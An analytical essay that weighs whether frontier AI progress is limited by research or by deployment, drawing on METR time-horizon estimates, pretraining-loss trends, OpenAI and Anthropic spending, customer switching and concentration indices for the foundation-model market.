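The deployment argument establishes almost nothing about frontier capability, and most of its supporters don't intend it to. The one exception is inside AI developers, where better use of an existing model can help to make the next one. Researchers credited OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with helping to generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra, according to The Rundown AI. But OpenAI did not have to sell anything to its own researchers, so the example involves deployment without go-to-market execution. OpenAI also expects the tasks that agents handle worst to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks, with computing power as another limit.

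The argument is strongest for deployed capability. Many firms have bought AI and do little with it, and models already do some tasks, such as watching a training run, well enough to be useful almost anywhere the results are easy to check. For those tasks, integrating the model and changing the procedure should help more than a better model would. The scarcest inputs seem to be product engineering that makes work easy to check and managers willing to change how their departments run. Sales ability seems less scarce. For tasks where models fail three times in four, or where a missed error would do serious harm, the evidence favours research as the bottleneck.

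The evidence for this argument is weakest on economic value. People Matters reports that in a survey of 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries by the accounting firm PwC, 56% reported neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI, and only 12% reported both. It also cites a survey by the company Section in which 19% of executives claimed that AI saved them more than 12 hours a week, compared with only 2% of non-managers. The executives' claim is hard to reconcile with the central banks' finding that senior executives use AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. The two surveys asked different people, but claims of time saved are probably weak evidence without some record of the work.

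The executives that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed also expect little from the next few years of adoption. They forecast that over three years AI would raise productivity by 1.4% (less than half a percent a year), raise output by 0.8%, and cut employment by 0.7%. They made these forecasts by January 2026, before most of the year's gains in capability, and may well have revised them since. But if they are roughly right about their own firms, closing the overhang at the pace they expect would be worth far less than the overhang's size suggests.

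## The case that research is the bottleneck

People who think research is the bottleneck argue that frontier capability comes from research and computing power, not from sales. They also say that customers move quickly to better models, so research limits developers' revenue as well as what their models can do. They expect executives' modest forecasts for AI and productivity to rise as models improve, even if firms get no better at adopting them.

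Anthropic makes a strong version of this case to investors. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. As with OpenAI and the overhang, the company is raising money for what it describes as decisive.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion may hold only for individual companies, because a developer with a better model can grow by taking customers from a rival. Research limits the whole industry's revenue only if people use better models for work that nobody was giving to AI before.

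### Does research still pay?

Research raises frontier capability almost by definition. The claim that more research still raises it by a lot is worth testing, because developers could have reached the point where another billion dollars bought almost no improvement.

METR's time horizons are the best-known evidence that they haven't. METR fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer, and the model's horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Suppose a model completes 90% of tasks that take a person one hour, 50% of those that take eight hours and 20% of those that take thirty. Its horizon is eight hours, although it still fails one in ten of the one-hour tasks. Kinniment and colleagues found that this 50% horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, so "27 hours" means that a model has an even chance of completing a 27-hour task, not that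 it is reliable on all shorter ones.

METR's original curve treats equal multiples of task length as equal steps in difficulty, so going from 3 minutes to 30 counts as much as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The statistician William Fithian (2026) checked this against 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models, while outside that range difficulty rose fairly steadily with each multiple. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models passed 30 minutes some time ago, so this correction makes their recent gains look more difficult to achieve than the original curve suggests.

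The growth rate is also more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), a forum contributor, redid the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for METR's uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time could still be biased if METR happened to recruit stronger people for the harder tasks, because their quick times would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler had no data to test for this.

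Long tasks are scarce, which makes METR's time-horizon estimates noisier. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, made early in 2026, had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this was much too low. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her January prediction, though it comes from a harder set of tasks.

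In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls this loss an excellent research tool, partly because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The loss doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score.

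In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5 in 2022, all measured on text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If the losses use natural logarithms, perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among) fell at a rate of about 2% a year at first and about 14% a year later. The acceleration is surprising because the usual scaling laws imply that each further reduction in loss takes more computing than the one before.

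This trend may not last. The forum user gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition together. According to gw, OpenAI had also failed to scale up pretraining for two years before that. The company may have fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research and used computing power it already had. If so, the steep line shows OpenAI catching up, and extending it into 2027 would be a mistake. Even in that case, research and computing power brought the loss down.

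A sevenfold change in the rate at which loss falls also doesn't mean sevenfold faster progress in what models can do. Ben Lorica writes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. This year, the fall in loss has sped up while two broad capability indices have stayed on trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation from METR researchers, that models differ in how much they gain from producing more output tokens, as in long reasoning. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note.

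Research is still making models more capable, probably at an increasing rate. Whether it is the bottleneck depends on how much the extra capability is worth to users, since an input can grow fast just because it is easy to increase.

### From test scores to useful work

The gains are uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, which makes them natural targets for reinforcement learning. Models did worse on some work in METR's November tests that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

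In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong of the research organisation Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although the six included the top two models on Epoch's capability index. Epoch's staff presumably know how to use AI, so the models are unlikely to have fallen short because staff lacked training.

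Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap between AI's performance on tests and at work. For September 2026, an extrapolation from capability scores suggests that a model can complete tasks of up to 26.7 hours 80% of the time. Naam's central estimate from OpenAI's internal data is about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter. Some of the difference may come from the extrapolation, since METR did not measure the 26.7 hours directly. Some may come from researchers giving agents tasks that nobody could have finished, an objection Naam discusses. Even if the true ratio is ten, a manager who relied on the chart and expected AI to do a day's work would be badly disappointed.

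If models are much weaker at messy work than at tests, then test scores are a less reliable measure of progress, but the case that research is the bottleneck is stronger. The capability overhang would be smaller than it looks, because part of it would be work that the models can't yet do.

There is some direct evidence that a better model helps people who change nothing else. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight working hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot is close to half of the two-department experiment that would settle the dispute in a given office, since it compared two models but had no group with extra training.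 It also used a technical task with a measurable result, and we would expect a new model to help most with that kind of task.

### What developers spend their money on

Developers spend heavily on research, as we would expect if research limits revenue. In 2025, OpenAI spent $34 billion, including about $19 billion on research and development and close to $6 billion on sales and marketing, against revenue of $13 billion. These figures are from the Financial Times, as reported by Alina Maria Stan (2026) in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*.

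Kahn describes $9.7 billion of Anthropic's spending in the first half of 2026 as the cost of computing and infrastructure for research, but that figure is almost certainly the company's whole research budget, including salaries. R&D World gives $9.74 billion as Anthropic's entire research and development spending for the same period. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives a smaller figure for all the company's computing, including what it uses to serve customers. That smaller total is right, because subtracting the third-quarter figure from the investor-research site Sacra ($9.863 billion) from its nine-month figure ($18.808 billion) leaves exactly $8.945 billion.

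Anthropic's spending on selling is harder to determine, but its other financial figures give an upper limit. Revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million imply operating costs of about $17 billion. Subtracting $9.74 billion for research and $2.4 billion for serving customers leaves about $4.8 billion for sales, marketing, administration and everything else.

| | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
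|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $13.1bn | $16.3bn |
| Operating costs | $34bn | $17.0bn |
| Research and development | about $19bn (56% of costs) | $9.7bn (57%) |
| Sales and marketing | nearly $6bn (about 17%) | at most $4.8bn (28%) |
| Serving customers | at most about $9bn (27%) | $2.4bn (14%) |

OpenAI and Anthropic devote almost the same share of their costs to research, although OpenAI's costs were far above its revenue and Anthropic's only slightly above. Anthropic's spending on selling looks higher than it is, because the company counts its cloud partners' share of sales as revenue and then records it as a sales and marketing cost, according to Futurum Group.

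OpenAI is behaving as if research were its bottleneck, assuming it puts each extra dollar where it expects the largest return. Heavy spending on research isn't enough to show this, since research may only be expensive. But under that assumption, the last dollar OpenAI spent on research was worth as much to the company as the last dollar it spent on selling, because otherwise it would have moved money from one to the other. Increasing research by 10% would cost about $1.9 billion, and increasing sales and marketing by 10% would cost about $0.6 billion, so the extra research must be worth about three times as much to OpenAI.

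That describes what OpenAI believes, and it rests on a generous assumption. Having just raised $122 billion from investors, OpenAI may not weigh every dollar carefully. It may also spend on research to avoid falling behind, in which case much of the research's value comes from customers who would otherwise have gone to a rival. It may also want to spend more on sales but be unable to hire and train good people fast enough.

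### How quickly customers move

More than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models six months old or less, according to Azeem Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in charts*. This figure, from the company's prospectus, is the strongest statistic for the claim that customers follow the best model. Azhar concludes that new models seem to be the key to growth.

A high share of revenue from recent models doesn't prove that customers sought them out. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At that pace, a developer could get nearly all its revenue from models under six months old without any customer choosing them, if it made each new version the default, charged no more for it and eventually retired the old one. Similarly, most of a phone company's customers may run recent software without having bought the phone for it.

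Some of the movement must be voluntary, though. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by consumption, and a business that uses the API usually names the model it wants in each request. It has to test a new model before switching, since the change can break an application that worked well with the old one. Model developers have generally kept old models available for longer than six months, so most of the customers who moved could have waited. But a customer who moves to a better model at the same price shows only that the model is better, not that it is worth extra work or money. Others may have moved to save money, since Opus 5.5 costs 40% less per task. Research also makes answers cheaper, but cheaper answers can reduce revenue as easily as raise it.

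Data on the same customers before and after a release, with the old model still on sale at its old price, would help show whether research had brought in new work. It had if customers spent more in total and gave the new model tasks they used to give to people, but not if they only sent the same requests to a different model. Anthropic must have this data, but the 80% figure combines the two cases.

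Anthropic's contracts are indirect evidence that it worries about customers leaving. Kahn reports that it has increasingly tried to move large customers into non-cancelable multi-year deals with a minimum spend, in return for cheaper tokens. A company offers a discount like this when it thinks the customer might otherwise leave. Since these customers could switch to OpenAI or Google with little notice, Anthropic needs new models just to keep its current revenue.

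### Anthropic's slower third quarter

If customers follow quality, a developer's sales should suffer when its models fall behind. Something like this happened to Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026. Its revenue rose 45% in three months to $16.8 billion, a result Mowshowitz considers disappointing, after a period when its models compared poorly with rivals' in practical quality. Mowshowitz writes that people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive.

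Growth of 45% in a quarter is slow only compared with the previous quarter. The third-quarter figures imply revenue of about $11.6 billion in the second quarter, which leaves about $4.7 billion for the first. Revenue therefore grew by nearly 150% in the second quarter and 45% in the third. The dollar increase fell much less sharply, from about $6.9 billion to about $5.2 billion. Most of the fall in the growth rate comes from the larger base, since adding another $6.9 billion in the third quarter would have meant growth of only about 60%.

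Several things changed besides the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals', so this is not a clean natural experiment. Mowshowitz mentions problems over how long Anthropic keeps data from Fable's users, which could deter a bank however capable the model is, and claims that consumption is seasonally weak in the third quarter. Rivals may also have cut prices or hired more salespeople.

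Computing capacity is another possible cause. By Sacra's figures, Anthropic earned 2.08 times its computing cost in the second quarter and 1.72 times in the third, and the company attributed its lower margin mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. Companies pay extra for short-term computing when they need more than they have. If Anthropic needed it to serve customers, demand was strong and a shortage of chips was limiting sales, but if it needed it for research, demand may still have been weak.

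The episode fits the claim that customers follow quality, but the effect seems to have been modest. Anthropic's customers didn't leave in large numbers when they could get a better model elsewhere. At most, fewer new customers came, or existing ones increased their use more slowly. Some of the business that Anthropic missed probably went to OpenAI, in which case the industry lost less than Anthropic did. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so that quarter's results will provide a second observation, though it will have confounders too.

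### People, ideas or computing power

If research is the bottleneck, the obvious candidates for what limits it are people, good ideas and computing power. Which one it is matters in practice, because AI that could do researchers' work would end a shortage of people but might worsen a shortage of chips.

Much of the money goes on computing. If all $2.4 billion that Anthropic spent on serving customers went on computing, the other $6.5 billion or so of its first-half computing bill presumably went mostly on research. That amount equals two thirds of its research budget. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, and close to half went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, though that share includes the cost of serving customers.

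*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) found that the number of researchers needed to double the density of computer chips had grown more than 18-fold since the early 1970s. If AI research follows the same pattern, developers need ever more research effort to keep up the same pace. But a good idea can reduce the need for chips by making training more efficient. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), thinks such gains are a very large part of the recent acceleration.

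Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well researchers and computing can replace each other in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, computing became cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If the two are good substitutes, developers should have responded by using a lot more computing per researcher, and if they are poor substitutes, the ratio should hardly have moved. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which computing per researcher rises when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing. (In the formula that defined a bottleneck, σ = 1/(1 − r), so r = 0.5 means σ = 2 and r = −2 means σ = 1/3.)

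Whitfill and Wu got two very different estimates of σ. When they counted all research computing alike, σ was about 2.6, which would make researchers and computing good substitutes. When they instead counted the number of experiments a developer could run at close to the scale of its largest models, σ was close to zero, which would mean that adding computing helps little without adding researchers, and vice versa. The largest models were growing so fast that each such experiment became more expensive even as computing became cheaper, and developers did not make up for this by using more researchers per experiment.

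Suppose AI gives a developer ten times as much research labour while its computing power stays the same. With equal weights in the formula and σ = 2.6, research output rises about 4.6 times. With σ = 1/3, it rises by 41% and can never rise by much more, however many researchers the developer adds. With σ at zero, it doesn't rise at all.

The choice between the two estimates depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Clever researchers can save a lot of computing when a test on a small model predicts how a large one will behave, but they can't avoid full-scale runs for ideas whose benefits appear only at that scale. Both kinds of idea probably exist. The data cover only four companies and a few years, which is too little to settle the question, and they end before agents did much research.

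Agents supply labour that runs on chips. A developer short of researchers can start another thousand copies of its best model, but those copies use computing power that could have run experiments, so the shortage of people becomes a shortage of computing power. In OpenAI's survey of its staff, the median respondent would give up a smaller share of the team's computing power than of its headcount to keep frontier agents, which suggests that staff would already miss the computing power more.

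The closest look at whether AI is speeding up research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also reports that METR thought AI's contribution to research was probably responsible for most of the increase, and saw no bottleneck or steeply diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR also said much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

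The forum user nostalgebraist offers a rival interpretation in a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after METR's report. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason with large-scale reinforcement learning, and Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. If AI agents had caused the second doubling, we might expect the industry's frontier to be advancing at four times its original speed, but each company seems to have sped up only once. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

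Growth in computing complicates both readings. Anthropic's computing bill rose 3.8 times between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, so the company was adding chips while it was adding agents. Under those conditions, the speed of research could have doubled with σ at 2.6 or with σ near zero. A useful test would measure how fast a developer progresses when its agents improve but its supply of computing stays fixed.

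### The loop between revenue and research

People who think the dispute is mistaken make the good point that sales pay for research and research produces something to sell. Several steps connect one customer's payment to the next model, and some are much more certain than others.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about $7.2 billion of its $16.3 billion in revenue on computing to answer customers' requests, sales staff, cloud partners and administration. The remaining $9 billion or so covered about 93% of its research budget. OpenAI had no revenue left for research in 2025. Its other costs were about $15 billion and its revenue was $13.1 billion, so investors paid for all of the research and some of the other costs. They presumably did so because they expected sales later, so the link between research and revenue was less direct and depended on investors' confidence.

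Next, the developer spends the money on computing power, though it must reserve the capacity long before the revenue arrives. Anthropic says in its prospectus that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to pay for what it has already promised to buy. Customers and researchers then compete for the same machines. When demand is unexpectedly strong, a developer has to choose between turning customers away and delaying experiments, so more sales can slow research in the short run.

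Customers' use of a model can also supply training signal. When Claude proposes a fix, the programmer's tests pass or fail, and the programmer keeps, edits or discards the change. A model developer with permission to use this information learns which tasks its model gets wrong. It can then build similar practice tasks, have the model attempt them many times, and reinforce the attempts that pass. This works well where a computer can check the result. It works less well for insurance claims, where a handler may approve a decision because it was right or only because the handler was busy. Business customers also often forbid developers to train on their data. Developers can still get signal without selling, from their own staff, who use the models heavily, and from tasks they pay experts to write.

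Finally, the better model goes on sale, existing customers switch to it, and new ones may sign up. The whole cycle takes months at least.

The loop is real, but it doesn't show that research and selling matter equally. A little algebra makes this clear. Let R be the percentage change in revenue and C the percentage change in capability. A research push raises capability directly by c, and a sales push raises revenue directly by s. Each 1% of capability adds a% to revenue, and each 1% of revenue adds b% to capability by paying for research. Then

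R = s + aC and C = c + bR

Solving the two equations (with ab less than 1) gives

R = (s + ac) / (1 − ab) and C = (c + bs) / (1 − ab)

The loop multiplies the revenue from both kinds of push by the same factor, 1/(1 − ab), so whichever raised revenue more without the loop, s or ac, still does with it. The loop does change how the pushes affect capability, because selling now contributes bs instead of nothing.

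Suppose a = 0.8 and b = 0.3. A research push that directly raises capability by 10% ends up raising it by 13.2% and revenue by 10.5%. A sales push that directly raises revenue by 5% ends up raising it by 6.6% and capability by 2%. These values of a and b are invented, and nobody has good estimates of either. The evidence on Anthropic's customers was meant to show how large a is, and that still matters even if capability and revenue each raise the other.

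The loop could also change. If AI comes to do most of the research, developers will need fewer people and perhaps less information from customers, but they will still need chips. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, enough to fund research for almost seven years with no customers, at the rate it spent in the first half of the year. But Kahn puts its total commitments for computing, including leased chips, at as much as $750 billion. To pay that, Anthropic would need either far more sales or investors willing to put in several times what they have so far.

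## How concentrated foundation-model development is

The evidence is mixed on whether a handful of developers dominate the market for foundation models and can dictate terms to anyone who builds on them. Only one kind of research is confined to those companies. Both points weaken the argument that, if research is the bottleneck and only a few companies can do it, everyone else might as well concentrate on selling.

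### Few sellers and powerful sellers

An oligopoly is a market with so few large sellers that each has to consider how the others will react when it changes its prices or products. Being in an oligopoly doesn't by itself make sellers powerful, because competition between even two of them can push prices close to cost. Economists call this Bertrand competition. Suppose two developers sell models that customers consider equally good, and each spends $2 on computing to process a million tokens. If both charge $5, either could win nearly all the business by charging $4.90. The other would then charge $4.80, and the price would keep falling until it was close to $2.

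Prices stay high if the models differ, if customers find it hard to switch, if sellers coordinate on prices, or if sellers lack capacity. Google was short of computing power for much of 2026, and Anthropic paid extra for short-term supply. A developer that can't serve more requests has little reason to cut prices to attract them, so the chip shortage may be protecting developers from a price war.

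The effect of concentration therefore depends on whether sellers can hold prices well above cost and keep out the newcomers that high prices attract. The OECD's brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) calls the model market "highly oligopolistic" because entry is so expensive. It also describes strong competition to lead on quality and price, with developers staying in front for only a few months.

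### Why one developer might win

Vipra and Korinek argued in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (September 2023) that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve the market more cheaply than several because training a model costs the same however many customers use it.

Suppose training a model costs $1 billion, running it costs $2 per million tokens, and customers want 1,000 trillion tokens. A single developer serving all of them has an average cost of $3 per million tokens, $2 for running the model and $1 for training it. If five developers each train a model and share the customers equally, the average cost rises to $7, because each developer spreads its $1 billion over a fifth of the tokens and so spends $5 per million on training.

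This handicap shrinks as the market grows. With ten times the demand, the single developer's average cost is $2.10 and the five rivals' is $2.50. But if training also becomes ten times as expensive, the costs return to $3 and $7. Korinek and Vipra's later paper, *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), cites an estimate that spending on computing for frontier systems had roughly tripled every year for 15 years. The market can support several developers only if demand keeps up with that spending. Demand for Anthropic's products has kept up so far in 2026, with the company's revenue more than tripling between the first quarter and the third.

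Chips and staff are scarce too. In *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (January 2026), Küsters and Kullas still considered computing power the most significant bottleneck in the supply of generative AI. Large developers can reserve it years ahead, which leaves less for newcomers. Korinek and Vipra point out that researchers generally prefer employers with enough computing power for frontier work. A developer short of chips will therefore probably be short of researchers as well. A popular product also supplies usage data that helps improve the next model.

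Regulators have worried more about who controls these inputs than about how many developers there are. According to Korinek and Vipra, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority warned in 2024 that the firms controlling critical inputs might restrict access to them. It also warned that companies already strong in consumer or business markets could distort competition in models, and that partnerships among the largest firms could extend their dominance.

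The OECD brief mentions that models could also affect concentration by helping to improve themselves. If a leading developer's models did most of its research, the developer might pull away from rivals with weaker models and fewer chips. Anthropic's plan to "close the loop" depends on something like this. If the plan works, the lead may not keep changing hands as it has over the past few years.

### What has happened to entry and prices

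Foundation-model development has not become a natural monopoly. When Vipra and Korinek wrote their first paper, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technical lead. Fourteen months later, they counted 16 developers with models that surpassed the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where people compare two models' answers without knowing which is which. OpenAI's best model was first with a score of 1340 and Anthropic's was fourth with 1286, which means people would prefer OpenAI's answer about 58% of the time. Many observers thought prices barely covered the cost of running the models, and Korinek and Vipra judged that the leading developers were close to Bertrand competition.

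They also give xAI as an example of how quickly a newcomer could reach the front. Elon Musk founded it in March 2023, and 17 months later its Grok-2 model was among the best models from the top three developers. xAI could do this because it had the money and could hire people who knew how to train large models. Staff who leave a developer take much of their knowledge with them, as when former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, so scarce talent can help entrants as well as incumbents.

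Money has since become a higher barrier. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. If that cost kept tripling every year, an equivalent run in 2026 would cost about $3.5 billion, not counting failed experiments or salaries. Anthropic's research spending of $9.7 billion in six months suggests that this extrapolation is plausible. A newcomer with enough money could still enter the field, but few people could provide that much.

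Entry has been much easier below the very top. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026, while the number of available text models rose from 22 to 453. It also counts developers on what it calls the AI Economic Frontier, meaning those that offer the best performance available at some price. That number rose from two to eight in about three years, but a cheap and fairly weak model can qualify, so fewer than eight developers may be able to train a model as good as the best.

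The OECD's quality-adjusted index of language-model prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, so prices roughly halved each year. We would expect this under strong competition, but a monopolist whose costs were falling as fast might also cut its prices. The index measures the price of a given level of quality, so customers who always want the newest model may save much less. A company that moves work from chatbots to agents may see its bill rise.

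### Measuring concentration

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, which is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

Squaring market shares gives large firms extra weight. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and four equal-sized firms score 4 × 25², or 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is easier to picture.

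US competition agencies' 2023 merger guidelines class a market as highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. The agencies presume that a merger in such a market is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100. (Combining firms with shares of 10% and 6% raises it by 2 × 10 × 6, or 120.) The threshold for high concentration in the 2010 guidelines was 2,500, so a market with an index between 1,800 and 2,500 could have been reclassified as highly concentrated in 2023 without any change in firms' shares.

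The concentration score for foundation models depends mostly on what one counts. The supply-chain study *Artificial Intelligence* gives one index based on how many frontier models each developer released in 2025, and another based on usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, used a language model to extract business relationships, such as supply deals and partnerships, from more than 13,000 public documents. They then calculated each organisation's share of the relationships involving AI models.

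For the investment firm Menlo Ventures, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) surveyed 495 decision-makers at US companies in November 2025. In *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, they estimated that Anthropic received 40% of enterprise spending on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. These three shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares, of 2,770. The remaining 12% went to Meta's Llama, Cohere, Mistral and many smaller suppliers, and would add only 144 to the index even if a single firm had all of it.

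Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 executives at very large companies around the world. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) puts OpenAI's share of spending at about 56%. That share alone adds more than 3,100 to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index.

| What is counted | Source | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business relationships involving AI models, 2022–26 | Cen and colleagues | 360 | 28 |
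| Frontier models released in 2025, by developer | *Artificial Intelligence* | about 490 | 20 |
| Usage on OpenRouter, July 2026 | *Artificial Intelligence* | 1,149 | 9 |
| US enterprise spending on models, late 2025 | Tully and colleagues | at least 2,770 | at most 3.6 |
| Very large companies' spending on models, January 2026 | Wang and colleagues | at least about 3,100 | at most 3.2 |
| For comparison: cloud infrastructure, 2025 | *Artificial Intelligence* | 1,410 | 7 |

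The two lowest scores are weak evidence about market power. The supply-chain study's index of 490 gives equal weight to each of the 164 models released in 2025 that it classes as frontier models, whether millions of people use the model or nobody does. A count of business relationships likewise treats a small pilot project as equal to a contract worth billions. Cen and colleagues say weighting by revenue would probably show more concentration. The counts do show that many organisations can release a serious model or take part in the trade, which is relevant to who can do research.

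Cen and colleagues also conclude that concentration across the whole AI supply chain is rising, but not all of their measures support this. The best-connected 10% of organisations have a growing share of the relationships. Yet the equivalent number of equal organisations has also grown, so the HHI has fallen. Both can happen when hundreds of small firms join, because the top 10% then includes more firms. Together they can hold a larger share of the relationships even though each of the very largest firms holds a smaller one.

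Spending is the best of these measures for judging whether developers have power over their customers, and both surveys put the market well above 1,800. Menlo, which has invested in Anthropic, found Anthropic ahead, while Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, found OpenAI ahead. This difference may come from their samples rather than from bias. Andreessen Horowitz left out startups that sell AI coding tools, while Menlo's weighting included startups' applications. Anthropic is strongest in coding, where Menlo estimates it has 54% of spending to OpenAI's 21%. Neither sample was random, so the exact shares are unreliable, but the market would be highly concentrated under either set.

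The index also doesn't show changes in which company leads. By Menlo's estimates, OpenAI had 50% of the enterprise market in 2023, Anthropic 12% and Google 7%. Those shares give an index of at least 2,693, close to the figure for 2025, even though OpenAI had lost nearly half its share by then and Anthropic had overtaken it. Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025) gave Anthropic 32%, OpenAI 25%, Google 20% and Llama 9%, for an index of at least 2,130. A leader that can lose half its share in two years has less market power than an index above 2,500 would normally suggest.

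### How easily customers can switch

OpenAI could lose share that fast partly because many customers already buy from its rivals. Wang and colleagues found that 81% of the companies they surveyed were using or testing at least three model families, up from 68% in a survey less than a year earlier. These companies have already approved the other suppliers and can move work between them, although they still have to test each application on the new model. The largest customers can also bargain, because losing one would noticeably reduce a developer's revenue. According to Fried, Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

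But switching may be getting harder. Wang and colleagues report that many OpenAI customers still run older models because they adopted them early and they "work well enough", which they see as a sign of rising switching costs. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes how a customer gradually fits its data, procedures, security checks and staff skills to one supplier. An application company that only exchanges text with a model can replace it fairly easily. The insurer whose agents have permission to read and change its records might have to repeat months of security work to replace its model. If more customers become like the insurer, developers will find it easier to raise prices even if the number of developers stays the same.

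A company that uses models from three developers can still depend on the same cloud company or chip designer for all of them. Marciniak points out that models that appear to compete may share such a supplier, so a shortage or price rise there would affect them all.

### Competition from open-weight models

Open-weight models limit what the developers of closed models can charge. Several companies can host the same open-weight model, and competition between them pushes its price towards the cost of running it. Suppose an open-weight model saves the insurer $5 per claim after all costs, and a closed model would save $7 before the developer takes any profit. The developer can take at most $2 of profit per claim, because above that the insurer would save more with the open-weight model. If the open-weight model improves and saves $6.50, the limit falls to 50 cents.

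The best open-weight models are now Chinese, and they are some months behind the best closed ones. That lag matters more when the best models are improving faster. If the lag is six months and the length of task that models can complete doubles every seven months, as it once did, the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as the best open-weight model can. With METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months, the ratio is about 3.2. Open-weight developers could therefore stay the same number of months behind while the gap in what their models can do widens. This makes no difference for routine work that both kinds of model do well, and there the open-weight model still holds down the price.

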